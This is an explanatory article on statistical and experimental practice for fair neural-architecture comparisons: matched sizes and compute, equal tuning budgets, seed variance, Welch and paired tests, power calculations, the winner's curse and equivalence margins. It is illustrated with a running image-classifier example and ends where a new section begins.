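# Fair Comparison of Neural Network Architectures: Matched Sizes, Random Seeds, Learning Rates and Tuned Baselines

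## What an architecture comparison is and what can distort it

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a prediction. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before it. The network's *architecture* is the layout of its layers and connections, not the way it is trained. For example, adding a shortcut from the second layer to the sixth in a row of eight layers creates a different architecture. In an architecture comparison, researchers train two networks with different layouts and measure which predicts better, usually to support a claim that a new layer improves on earlier ones.

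The difference is easier to measure than to explain, since a new layer is rarely the only change. It tends to add parameters and computation, and its inventors have often spent longer tuning the network that contains it than the baseline. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described a series of published improvements that were credited to complex architectures but came from better training settings. The problem persists. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, a proposal for a public platform that tests language-model designs, complain that academic comparisons are often small and their baselines inconsistent. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analyzed 10,000 experiments by AI agents to determine whether the agents were finding better architectures or merely adjusting settings. Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, but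 the networks differed in their whole main body. Among experiments that shared one main body, the choice of a smaller component explained only 3.5%, and most claims about a new layer look more like that case.

### How a network learns

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a layer as a set of neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. For example, inputs of 2, −1 and 3 with weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4 give −2.0. The neuron then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, which lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. A block is a group of layers that designers treat as one unit and often repeat. The network's parameters are its weights and a constant that each neuron adds to its sum, and the *parameter count* is the number of parameters the network learns in training. A layer that connects 100 inputs to 50 neurons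 has 5,000 weights and 50 constants, or 5,050 parameters.

Training starts from random parameters. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples with known answers and computes the network's predictions and the loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the answers. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The program then calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. The *learning rate* sets the size of the step, so a rate of 0.3 moves the parameters three times as far as a rate of 0.1. Training is slow if the rate is too low, and it can fail to settle if the rate is too high.

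The learning rate is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that researchers choose before training. Others are the batch size (how many examples go into each step) and the width (how many neurons a layer has). To find good values, researchers run a *sweep*, a set of training runs that tries several values. A very small sweep might try four learning rates, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. The *tuning budget* is the number of configurations, or the amount of computation, allowed for finding a method's best settings.

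Researchers also divide their data into three parts. The steps above use the training set. Researchers keep the validation set out of those steps and use it to choose between settings. *Validation loss* is the prediction error on that set, and lower is better. If a learning rate of 0.1 ends with a validation loss of 0.27 and a rate of 0.3 ends with 0.31, the researchers keep 0.1. The chosen setting may score well partly because it happens to suit those particular validation examples, so the final score comes from the test set, which should not influence any choice.

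Computation is measured in *FLOPs*, or floating-point operations, which are the individual additions and multiplications that a model performs. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) note in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that training a language model takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹), or 1.2 × 10¹⁸, FLOPs.

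### A running example

Suppose a team has a small image classifier with 1 million parameters that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object. It labels 92.0% of a 10,000-picture test set correctly. The team adds a new block, retrains the network from scratch, and gets 92.6%. The gain of 0.6 percentage points means 60 more photographs labelled correctly. The network without the block is the *baseline*, the control to which the team compares its design.

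The block adds 200,000 parameters and a fifth more computation per image. The team tried 30 configurations for the new network, took the baseline's settings from an older paper, and trained each final network once.

Suppose the block has two parts, a filter and a gate. The team could remove the gate, retrain the network, and check whether the score falls. This experiment is an *ablation*, which removes or replaces one component to see what it contributed. If the network still scores 92.6% without the gate, the gate probably wasn't improving the score.

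The team might also have added its block to an already trained network. It could then keep the old layers *frozen*, so that further training changes only the block's 200,000 parameters, or choose *full retraining*, which changes all 1.2 million. Full retraining also trains the old layers further, so a higher score afterwards may come from that extra training or from the new block.

### Seven explanations for 0.6 points

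| Possible source of the gain | Control that tests it |
|---|---|
| More parameters | A baseline of the same size |
| More computation | A baseline that uses the same FLOPs |
| More training | The same number of steps and examples for both networks |
| Better-tuned settings | The same tuning budget for both networks |
| A lucky seed | Several runs of each network with different seeds |
| A choice made on the test data | A test set that nobody has used before |
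| A real effect of the block | All of the controls above, with a gain still left over |

The most obvious possible distortion is a difference in size. The team could widen the layers of its baseline until it too has 1.2 million parameters, making the two networks *parameter-matched*. If the wider baseline also reaches 92.6%, the result is no evidence that the block can do anything ordinary layers can't. Two networks with equal FLOPs are *compute-matched*, but they can still differ in size, because a network can use the same parameters more than once. Chen and colleagues trained one language model that passes its data twice through a single stored group of layers, and another that passes it once through each of two separate groups. The two models use equal FLOPs per token, but at one size the model with separate groups stored 11 blocks and the other only 8. Comparing them can test how much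 sharing parameters hurts performance at equal computation, but it can't support a claim about models of equal size.

Matching models on one quantity can also make them differ on another. Xian (2026), in *Shared Global KV with Layer-Specific Local History*, compared language models whose upper layers either keep a short memory of recent text or use only the current token. The memory requires extra computation, so Xian trained one of the control models for additional steps until the main arithmetic was equal. That control therefore trained on more text than the model with the memory. This makes the comparison a demanding test of the memory, because the additional training is useful to the control. No single experiment could have matched both computation and text here without changing the control in some other way.

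Even when models train for the same number of steps, the time at which they are compared can affect the result. Many training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wang and colleagues compare models only after the schedule has finished, because the ranking can reverse during that phase. If the team had stopped both of its classifiers halfway, it might have picked the wrong one.

Now suppose that the block does nothing. The search over 30 configurations would still probably have found better settings than the older paper's, and the improvement would have appeared in the results as an effect of the new block. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists this kind of selective tuning among the field's design faults, and *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, warns that a baseline chosen by a different procedure may be weak. *How to avoid machine learning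 pitfalls* (Lones, 2021) recommends the laborious remedy of implementing every model afresh, optimising each to the same degree, evaluating each several times, and only then testing whether the difference is significant.

Giving each design the same number of tuning trials does not always give each an equal chance, however. The lecture notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* describe how Adam, a widely used training algorithm, could look worse than a simpler one called Momentum when researchers tuned only the learning rate of each, because Adam has other settings that matter. The range of values searched is as important as the number of trials. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, treats a best value at the edge of the range as suspicious, since a better one may lie beyond it. When Xian tried the same three learning rates on three rival designs, all three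 did best at the highest, so the range was probably too narrow for all of them.

A run's result depends partly on its *seed*, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial parameters and the order of the examples. Two seeds produce different networks from identical settings. Suppose the team trains its baseline with five seeds and gets 91.7%, 91.9%, 92.0%, 92.2% and 92.3%. This spread is the *noise floor*, and the gain of 0.6 points is no larger, so a single run of each network is weak evidence about which is better. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a case in which one seed gave a result at the favourable extreme for one version of a design and at the unfavourable extreme for another, which exaggerated the gap between them.

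Two networks can start from different parameter values even when they use the same random seed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) removed one component of a language model and found that 53 of the 140 parameter groups common to both versions had different starting values, even with the same seed. The program had drawn its random numbers in a different order while building the smaller network. The component had seemed to have a large effect on how much the model benefited from a certain kind of training data. Copying the common starting values across made that effect indistinguishable from zero, but the smaller network still performed worse.

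Researchers can also distort a comparison deliberately by running many seeds and reporting only the favorable results. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulated this practice, called seed hacking, with results from an image classification task. Under a check based on standard deviations, a method with no real advantage came out ahead in between 345 and 402 of every 1,000 simulations. A paired t-test, which works on the differences between matched runs, reduced the number to between 141 and 191. That is still high, because a statistical test cannot correct for results having been selected beforehand.

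The same logic applies to the test set. If the team built ten versions of its block and reported the one with the highest test score, it used those 10,000 photographs to choose the design, so they no longer measure it independently. Lones adds that a community can do this collectively, even if each group uses a public test set only once. In practice, the damage may be less serious than one would expect. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over one hundred Kaggle competitions, where contestants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out data, and found little evidence of substantial harm. That is a good reason not to dismiss every result on an old benchmark, but even a small amount of selection could produce a gain of 60 photographs.

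Researchers can attribute an effect to the block only after ruling out the other explanations, and they seldom test all of them in one experiment. Xian came unusually close to doing so. The models with and without the memory had equal parameter counts, the model with the memory did better in all eight pairs of seeds, and its advantage remained on held-out test text. The comparison at equal computation had only two pairs of seeds, so that evidence is weaker.

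### Three questions about one block

Even a real effect may not be the one a reader wants to know about. A reader might want to know whether the block helps at fixed settings, whether it helps when both networks are each tuned to perform their best, or whether it is worth the extra resources it uses.

Google's tuning guide defines useful terms for the first two. A scientific hyperparameter is the one under study, here whether the classifier includes the block. A nuisance hyperparameter must be tuned separately for each version to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, which adds a caveat to the conclusion. If the team holds the learning rate at 0.1 for both classifiers, it learns only whether the block helps at that rate. The best rate usually depends on the architecture, so to learn whether the block helps in general, the team must treat the learning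 rate as a nuisance hyperparameter and tune it for each classifier.

The two answers can differ substantially. Chen and colleagues added a small operation to a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, without changing its parameter count or FLOPs. When both models used settings tuned for the ordinary transformer, the operation lowered the loss from 3.3275 to 3.3135, an improvement of 0.014. When each model used its own tuned settings, the loss fell from 3.3279 to 3.3057, an improvement of 0.022. Sharing the ordinary transformer's settings therefore understated the improvement by more than a third. These were single runs, but the ordinary transformer's two results differ by only 0.0004, which suggests that noise played a small part. Fixed settings favour the model they were tuned for, which may not be the new one.

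Researchers' budgets often determine which of these questions they can ask. Wang and colleagues describe three options, in order of increasing effort: reuse all of the baseline's settings, search again for the best model size and amount of training data, or do that search and also tune the learning rate and batch size. They suggest that reuse is reasonable when the new design resembles the baseline, but this advice isn't always reliable. In the transformer experiment, reuse distorted the result even though the change to the design was slight.

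Whether a block is worth adopting depends partly on what someone needs from the model. Google recommends adopting a change only when the improvement outweighs the added complexity, but complexity is only one possible drawback. Xian's design predicted text slightly better than a rival design that shares stored memory between neighbouring layers, with a perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token) 1.15% lower at equal training computation. However, it needed 19.6% more memory for its stored text in one measured workload. In that workload, it processed the prompt 16% faster than the rival but took 33% longer to complete a request with 128 further tokens. It completed the whole request faster than the rival with one further token, but more slowly with eight.

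## What the statistics of a few training runs can and cannot show

The team's gain of 0.6 points is the difference between two measured scores, and several things besides the block affect those scores. One way to keep them apart is to write the observed difference as a sum:

observed difference = architecture effect + tuning difference + seed noise + test-set sampling noise

The team wants to know the architecture effect, which is the gap that would remain if both designs had their best settings and the team could average over every possible seed and every photograph of the relevant kind. The tuning difference arises when one network's settings are closer to their best than the other's. Seed noise comes from the random choices in training. Test-set sampling noise comes from the choice of these 10,000 photographs, since another 10,000 might have suited the baseline better.

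Seed noise and sampling noise are equally likely to help either network, but the tuning difference usually helps the network whose inventors are running the experiment. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows, with a statistical model of both kinds of noise, that more training runs reduce seed noise and a larger test set reduces sampling noise. Neither changes the tuning difference. If the team trained each network a hundred times with its present settings, they would get a very precise estimate of the sum of the architecture effect and the tuning difference.

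### Sampling noise in the test set

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the measured value and the value it estimates. For a network that labels a proportion p of m photographs correctly, it is √(p(1 − p)/m), or 0.27 points for the baseline. If the team had tested its two networks on separate sets of photographs, the squares of their standard errors would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.38 points. The gap of 0.6 points is only 1.6 times that. Researchers usually want a ratio of at least 1.96, which chance alone would reach in 5% of cases.

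Both networks labelled the same photographs, so the difference in their accuracy depends only on the photographs that one network got right and the other got wrong. Suppose there are 400 of these, and the new network got 230 right and the baseline 170. The standard error of the difference is then about √400/10,000, or 0.20 points, and the gap of 0.60 points is three times as large. With 900 disagreements, split 480 to 420, the same gap is only twice its standard error. The team should therefore report how often its networks disagreed as well as their accuracies, because the accuracies alone don't determine the standard error.

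HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that two language models that each solve about half of them must differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance threshold in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. Averaging several answers to each problem in a paired comparison lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

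Wang also points out that training with different seeds doesn't reveal sampling noise, because every run is tested on the same questions. Conversely, the calculation with 400 disagreements treats the two trained networks as fixed, so it can't show what another seed would have produced. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the usual error bar for a 1,000-question benchmark was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

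Whether to count sampling noise depends on the claim. For a claim about one benchmark, the spread between runs is enough. Knopov and Shvai calculate that adding sampling noise would have needlessly raised the number of runs required for one sentiment task from 5 to 20 per method. A team making a claim about photographs in general has to count sampling noise, because a design that happens to suit these 10,000 photographs will keep that advantage however many seeds the team tries.

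### The standard error of a difference, and Welch's test

Suppose that a design's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of σ. The sum of n independent runs has a variance (squared standard deviation) of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. When one independent average is subtracted from another, their variances add, so with n runs of each design the variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. Its square root is the standard error:

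SE = σ√(2/n)

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

The team's five baseline runs have a mean of 92.02% and an estimated standard deviation of 0.24 points. If the new network varies by the same amount, the difference between one run of each has a standard error of 0.34 points, and the gap of 0.6 points is less than twice that. If the team also trains the new network with five seeds and gets 92.2%, 92.4%, 92.6%, 92.7% and 93.0%, the new network's mean is 92.58%, which is 0.56 points above the baseline mean, and its standard deviation is 0.30 points.

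The two standard deviations differ, so the appropriate test is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that they are equal. It divides the gap by its estimated standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂) = 0.56 / 0.173 = 3.24

Here x̄ is a mean, s an estimated standard deviation and n a number of runs. Because s is only an estimate, the threshold has to be higher than 1.96. How much higher depends on a quantity known as the degrees of freedom, which grows with the number of runs:

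ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

For these ten runs, ν is 7.6 and the team's value of 3.24 exceeds the threshold of 2.33. The p-value is about 0.013, meaning that two designs with equal average scores would produce a gap at least this large in about 13 of every 1,000 such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.16 to 0.96 points. Luck with seeds is now an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the team still can't tell whether the improvement is small or fairly large.

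Chance alone can produce a statistically significant difference between two sets of runs. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, with the same settings, on a simulated running task and got a p-value of 0.031 from Welch's test. When they repeatedly split a larger pool of identical runs into two groups, Welch's test gave false alarms slightly more often than the intended 5%, possibly because the scores did not follow a normal distribution. A test based on resampling the data gave false alarms in about 10% of cases when the groups were small.

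### Paired seeds

Researchers often train both designs with the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the two designs' scores have the same standard deviation σ and the scores within a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference over n pairs is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n (*FlowCred*, 2026). A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, as doubling the number of runs would. Pairing doesn't reduce the variance if the scores are uncorrelated, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) also notes.

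In architecture comparisons, the correlation between runs that share a seed may well be close to zero, since the same seed can give two architectures different starting values. Even when comparing two training methods for a single model, Knopov and Shvai found that sharing a seed barely changed the correlation between the methods' scores on individual images, which was 0.878 with matching seeds and 0.876 with different ones.

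Pairing also raises the t-test's threshold for significance when runs are few. Three pairs leave two degrees of freedom, and *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026), which used three paired seeds, gives the threshold as 4.303. An unpaired test on the same six runs has a threshold of about 2.78 if the variances are equal. A sign test, which counts only how many pairs each design won, can't produce a p-value below 2/2³, or 0.25, with three pairs. It takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05. By this test, Xian's eight wins in eight pairs at equal parameter count give a p-value of 0.008, while the two pairs at equal computation could not have given one below 0.5.

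### How little three runs reveal

Many papers report a mean and standard deviation from three runs, but three runs give only a very rough estimate of the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, where s is the standard deviation measured from n runs and σ is the true standard deviation. For n = 3, this quantity lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of cases. Solving for σ gives a 95% confidence interval from s√(2/7.38), or 0.52s, to s√(2/0.051), or about 6.3s.

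A worked example from Montana State University uses three laboratory measurements of bacteria, 7.13, 7.40 and 7.21. Their standard deviation is 0.14, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.07 to 0.87. Error bars from three training runs can likewise be several times too short.

The table gives this interval for other numbers of runs, mostly based on figures from GraphPad, a maker of statistics software. The last column gives the smallest true gap between two designs that an unpaired test would detect in 80% of experiments.

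| Runs per model | 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Gap detected with 80% power, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 0.74 to 1.52 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 0.8 |

Training the largest language models even a few times is too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper substitute, which is to measure how much the score varies among the last few saved versions of the model in a single run. This is better than having no estimate, but it doesn't directly measure variation between seeds, because the run uses only one.

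### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap that really exists. To see where the last column comes from, suppose that σ is known. An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps vary around the true gap δ, and 80% of them exceed the threshold if δ is a further 0.84 standard errors above it. So δ must equal 2.80 standard errors, or 2.80σ√(2/n), which gives

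n = 15.7 × σ²/δ²

Detecting a gap of one standard deviation therefore takes 16 runs per model, or 17 after correcting for the fact that σ is estimated. This correction matters much more with three runs per model, where its stricter threshold raises the smallest detectable gap from 2.3 standard deviations to about 3.1.

Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With three runs per model, a gap is significant only if it exceeds about 2.3 estimated standard deviations. A true gap of one standard deviation can therefore be significant only if the runs happen to greatly overestimate the gap or greatly underestimate the standard deviation.

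The November 2026 paper *Procedural Adversarial Learning* gives an example of a real difference that a five-seed test missed. The initial test found no significant difference between a new search method and four baselines. A simulation based on the noise in those runs assumed that the baselines' worst-case results were 1.5 times the new method's. The probability of detecting that difference was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with ten and 0.84 with fifteen. When the researchers ran fifteen seeds, the difference was significant against every baseline.

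The team's classifier has an estimated standard deviation of 0.24 points between runs. A gap of 0.6 points is 2.5 times that, so four runs per model should be enough to detect it. Detecting half that gap would take about a dozen. But the estimate comes from only five runs, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.69 points. At 0.69, detecting the 0.6-point gap would take 22 runs per model.

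Colas and colleagues worked through the same problem for a gap of 0.9 standard deviations with a one-sided test, and the correct number of runs was 17. A pilot study of five runs could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the calculation would then give only 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which few teams with large networks can manage. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten, and advises choosing the sample size for the smallest improvement that would matter. This is safer than using the gap from the pilot, which may be partly luck.

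The choice of score can matter as much as the number of seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of agent on a small grid-world game, with 30 seeds each, and separated the variation due to training from the variation due to random test games. About ten paired seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would take about a hundred, because 76% of the variation in that verdict was noise from the test games.

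### The lead that comes from trying more often

None of these tests accounts for the difference in tuning. The team tried 30 configurations of its new network and one of the baseline, and the best of 30 scores tends to be higher than a single score even when all the configurations are equally good on average.

The size of this effect follows from a short argument. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, and let Φ(x) be the probability that a single try scores below x, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The best of n independent tries is below x only if all of them are, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of that distribution is the expected best score:

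| Tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected lead over one try if the standard deviation is 0.24 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.49 |

A method with 20 tries has an expected lead of 1.87 standard deviations over an equally good baseline with one try. Giving the baseline three tries still leaves a lead of about one standard deviation. Going from one try to three raises the expected best result more than going from three to ten.

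If the 30 configurations are equally good and their results differ only because of seed noise, the team has selected a lucky run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) defines it as the upward bias in the observed performance of the best-scoring candidate. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this bias. A fresh test set removes only part of it, because a network that performs better thanks to a lucky seed will still perform better on new photographs.

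If the configurations differ in real quality, retraining with new seeds won't remove the advantage of having picked the best one. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 30 is then about 0.6 points better than a typical one. Such a difference could explain the team's p-value of 0.013 from five runs of each network. The only remedy is to search for better baseline settings too.

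In practice, the bias from selecting on noise can be smaller than such a calculation suggests. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, studied their own program, Orcetra, which automatically searches for a good model for a table of data. It had beaten two established programs on 57.1% of 513 datasets, but it had picked its best candidate by test score and had used a median of 120 seconds per dataset when the limit was 60. When they corrected both faults and reran it on 143 of the datasets, its share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and it was no longer significantly better than either established program.

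Zhang and Zhao also found that the selection had inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points. A standard upper bound for the best of K tries, σ√(2 ln K), was about five times as high. The bound assumes that each candidate's noise is independent, but all the candidates were scored on the same test examples, and an easy set raises every score together. This may also help explain why the Kaggle competitions showed so little damage from repeated testing. Most of Orcetra's false lead came from its extra computing time. On the 104 datasets where Zhang and Zhao could isolate the selection rule, the rule accounted for only 4.8 percentage points of the wins.

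### Expected performance for a given tuning budget

The best score depends on the number of tries, so it is hard to interpret without that number. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting a curve instead, which shows the expected validation score of the best configuration after one try, two tries and so on. Calculating the curve needs no extra training. After a random search over B configurations, the share of the B results that are at most v estimates the probability that a single try scores at most v. Raising that share to the power n estimates the probability that the best of n tries scores at most v.

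Suppose a search of four configurations gives 91.0%, 91.5%, 92.0% and 92.4%. If we draw two of these results at random with replacement (n = 2), the probabilities that the best is at most each value are 1/16, 4/16, 9/16 and 16/16. The values therefore have weights of 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best of two is 92.02%.

The curves for two designs can cross. On a task of sorting sentences into five levels of sentiment, with 50 tries each, logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network for budgets of up to about 10 tries, after which the network was better. A paper that allowed each method 5 tries and another that allowed 40 could therefore reach opposite conclusions, each correct for the budget used.

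The method can also estimate how much tuning went into an older result. For a 2018 paper on textual reasoning, the expected score matched the published one after 2 tries for the simplest baseline and 20 for the paper's proposed model. All the models improved substantially on their published scores with a large tuning budget.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, showed that the estimate is too low on average, because its formula in effect allows the same result to be drawn twice. In the example above, the average best score over the six possible pairs of different configurations is 92.12%, rather than the estimated 92.02%. In one of their simulations, with 25 tries in total, the bias reversed the ranking of two networks at the upper end of the curve. They give an unbiased formula, which averages over sets of different results. They also found that a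 common way of drawing 95% intervals around the curve captured the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives more reliable bands and recommends the median curve over the average.

A comparison can be unfair even if the curve is correct. As Dodge, Card and colleagues acknowledge, one try may take more compute for one design than for the other, and researchers may already know from years of experience roughly which settings suit a familiar design. They offer a useful rule for unequal budgets. If the method with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, since more tuning could only have helped it. If the method with the larger budget wins, as in the team's result, the cause may be the method, the budget or both.

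### Testing many designs at once

A 5% risk of a false alarm applies to one test. If the team tests ten versions of its block, none of which has any effect, and the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With twenty versions, it is about 64%.

The simplest safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, even when the tests are related, as they are when every version is compared with the same baseline. With ten versions, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.005. The team's p-value of 0.013 would be significant if the team had planned and tested a single design, but not if this was the best of ten.

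The stricter threshold lowers statistical power, so detecting a gap of one standard deviation takes about 29 runs per model, compared with 17 for a single test. The correction works only if the researchers count every version they tried, including the ones they left out of the paper.

### When two designs are the same for practical purposes

Researchers sometimes want to conclude that a component makes no difference, for example after removing the gate in an ablation. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough to show this, because a test with few runs will often miss a real effect. Researchers also need to define "no difference" in a way that an experiment can confirm.

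*Time for a change*, a 2016 tutorial on comparing classifiers, uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter, and suggests ±1 percentage point of accuracy. A Bayesian analysis then gives the probability that the true difference lies inside this region. Knopov and Shvai use a related non-Bayesian method, in which they consider two designs equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within a chosen margin.

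The team's 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.88 points. With a margin of ±1 point, the new network is significantly better than the baseline and also equivalent to it for practical purposes. Both can be true because, as *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes, a large enough sample can make any difference significant, however small. With a margin of ±0.5 points, the team can't conclude either that the networks are equivalent or that the difference is large enough to matter. Because the conclusion depends on the margin, the team should choose it before seeing the results. One point may be too generous here, since it amounts to 100 of the baseline's 800 errors.

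Showing equivalence takes more runs than most papers report. Knopov and Shvai started with two runs each of two training methods, whose average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They estimate that such an experiment had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of ±0.01. Raising that chance to 80% would take 12 runs per method if there were no true difference between the methods, and about 42 if the true difference equalled the observed one. These figures are rough because they rely on a noise estimate from only four runs.

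They then tested the approach on a public collection of small image classifiers. Ten pairs of runs were enough to show that two training algorithms gave accuracies within one point of each other, and that two choices of the nonlinear function in each neuron did too. When they repeated the analysis on every possible set of three pairs from the ten, only 3% to 7% of these sets led to the same conclusion.

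## Repeated runs: how much results vary with the random seed

Every calculation of power or equivalence needs an estimate of how much a model's score varies from run to run. The direct way to estimate this is to train the same model several times, changing only the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues did this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) for five combinations of task and architecture. They also varied the data sampling and the hyperparameter search, and found that all of these markedly affected the results.

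Ideally, researchers would repeat the whole hyperparameter search for every run, but few have enough computing power. Usually they search once and repeat only the final training. Every run then shares the chance effects of that one search, so averaging the runs removes less noise than it seems to. Bouthillier and colleagues showed that this shortcut comes closer to the ideal if researchers vary all the other random choices together, not just the initial parameters. It takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed to repeat the search for every run.

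### Noisy accuracy, steadier loss

Newer measurements come mostly from language models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained a standard transformer with eight different random seeds, using 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic comparisons of architectures. Accuracy varied by up to 4% on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), up to 3% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and 1% to 3% on similar tests. It varied by 8% and 9% on two tests of retrieving facts from a document.

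If these figures are the distance between the best and worst of eight runs, a swing of 4 points suggests a standard deviation of about 1.4, because that distance averages 2.85 standard deviations for normally distributed scores. The difference between single runs of two architectures would then have a standard deviation of 2.0 points and would have to reach about 3.9 to be significant. Allen-Zhu recommends disregarding any difference smaller than the swing, which is about right for one run of each design. By that standard, most of the architectural differences in the study were too small to count at this scale. One exception was the advantage of transformers on retrieval over designs that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory.

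Loss varies less between runs. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a model with 300 million parameters five times on 200 million tokens of text. The standard deviation of the validation loss was 0.0082, or about 0.2% of a loss near 3.6. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, the standard deviation was 0.003 across five runs of a model with 5.5 million parameters and about 0.006 across three runs of a model with 123 million.

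One reason for the contrast is that accuracy changes in jumps. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and a different seed raises its probability for the right one from 0.49 to 0.51. The model's answer goes from wrong to right, but the question's contribution to the loss falls only from 0.713 to 0.673. The loss is also averaged over far more predictions. Kim and colleagues' validation set has 4 million tokens, while many benchmarks have a few thousand questions or fewer.

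Loss isn't automatically the better measure, because architecture has small effects on it too. Chen and colleagues' small addition to a transformer lowered the loss by 0.014 when both models used the same settings. If each run had a standard deviation of 0.0082, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.012, so a gap of 0.014 could easily arise by chance. The noise in their setup was probably lower, but this shows why a team needs to measure its own. Even a loss that varies little between seeds can mislead. Allen-Zhu warns that some architectures reach a low loss early by memorizing quickly but do poorly on tests of reasoning.

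### Initial parameters and data order

Kim and colleagues separated the effects of the initial parameters and the data order by training five models under each of three conditions:

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial parameters and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial parameters only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources acted independently, their variances would add, and changing both would give a standard deviation of 0.0105. The measured value is lower, and either source alone produces nearly all of the variation. This may be because any small disturbance early in training changes the rest of the run, so a second disturbance adds little. Five runs per condition are too few to be sure of this, because a standard deviation estimated at 0.0082 could actually be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.024.

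Allen-Zhu also found that benchmark scores varied substantially when only the initial parameters changed and the data order stayed fixed. Training two architectures on the same data in the same order is sensible, but a single run of each is still unreliable.

### Why the same seed need not mean the same start

The seed determines the sequence of random numbers, and the program uses them in the order in which it builds the layers. Suppose the team's program builds the filter, then the gate, then the final layer. If the team removes the gate for an ablation, the final layer receives the numbers that would have gone to the gate, so it starts from different parameters even though both runs used the same seed. The same happens to every layer built after the missing part.

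This kind of mismatch can distort the ablation. Suppose the final layer gets poor initial weights in the version without the gate. That version scores lower, and the team credits the gate with a difference caused by the order in which the program built the layers.

A program can easily prevent this error by copying the shared parameters from one model to the other, or by giving each layer its own random number generator with a seed based on the layer's name. It can also check that the shared parameters match before training begins, which takes little computation. Repeated runs are still necessary, because a single matched start may happen to suit one design better than the other.

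### A lead that changed sides

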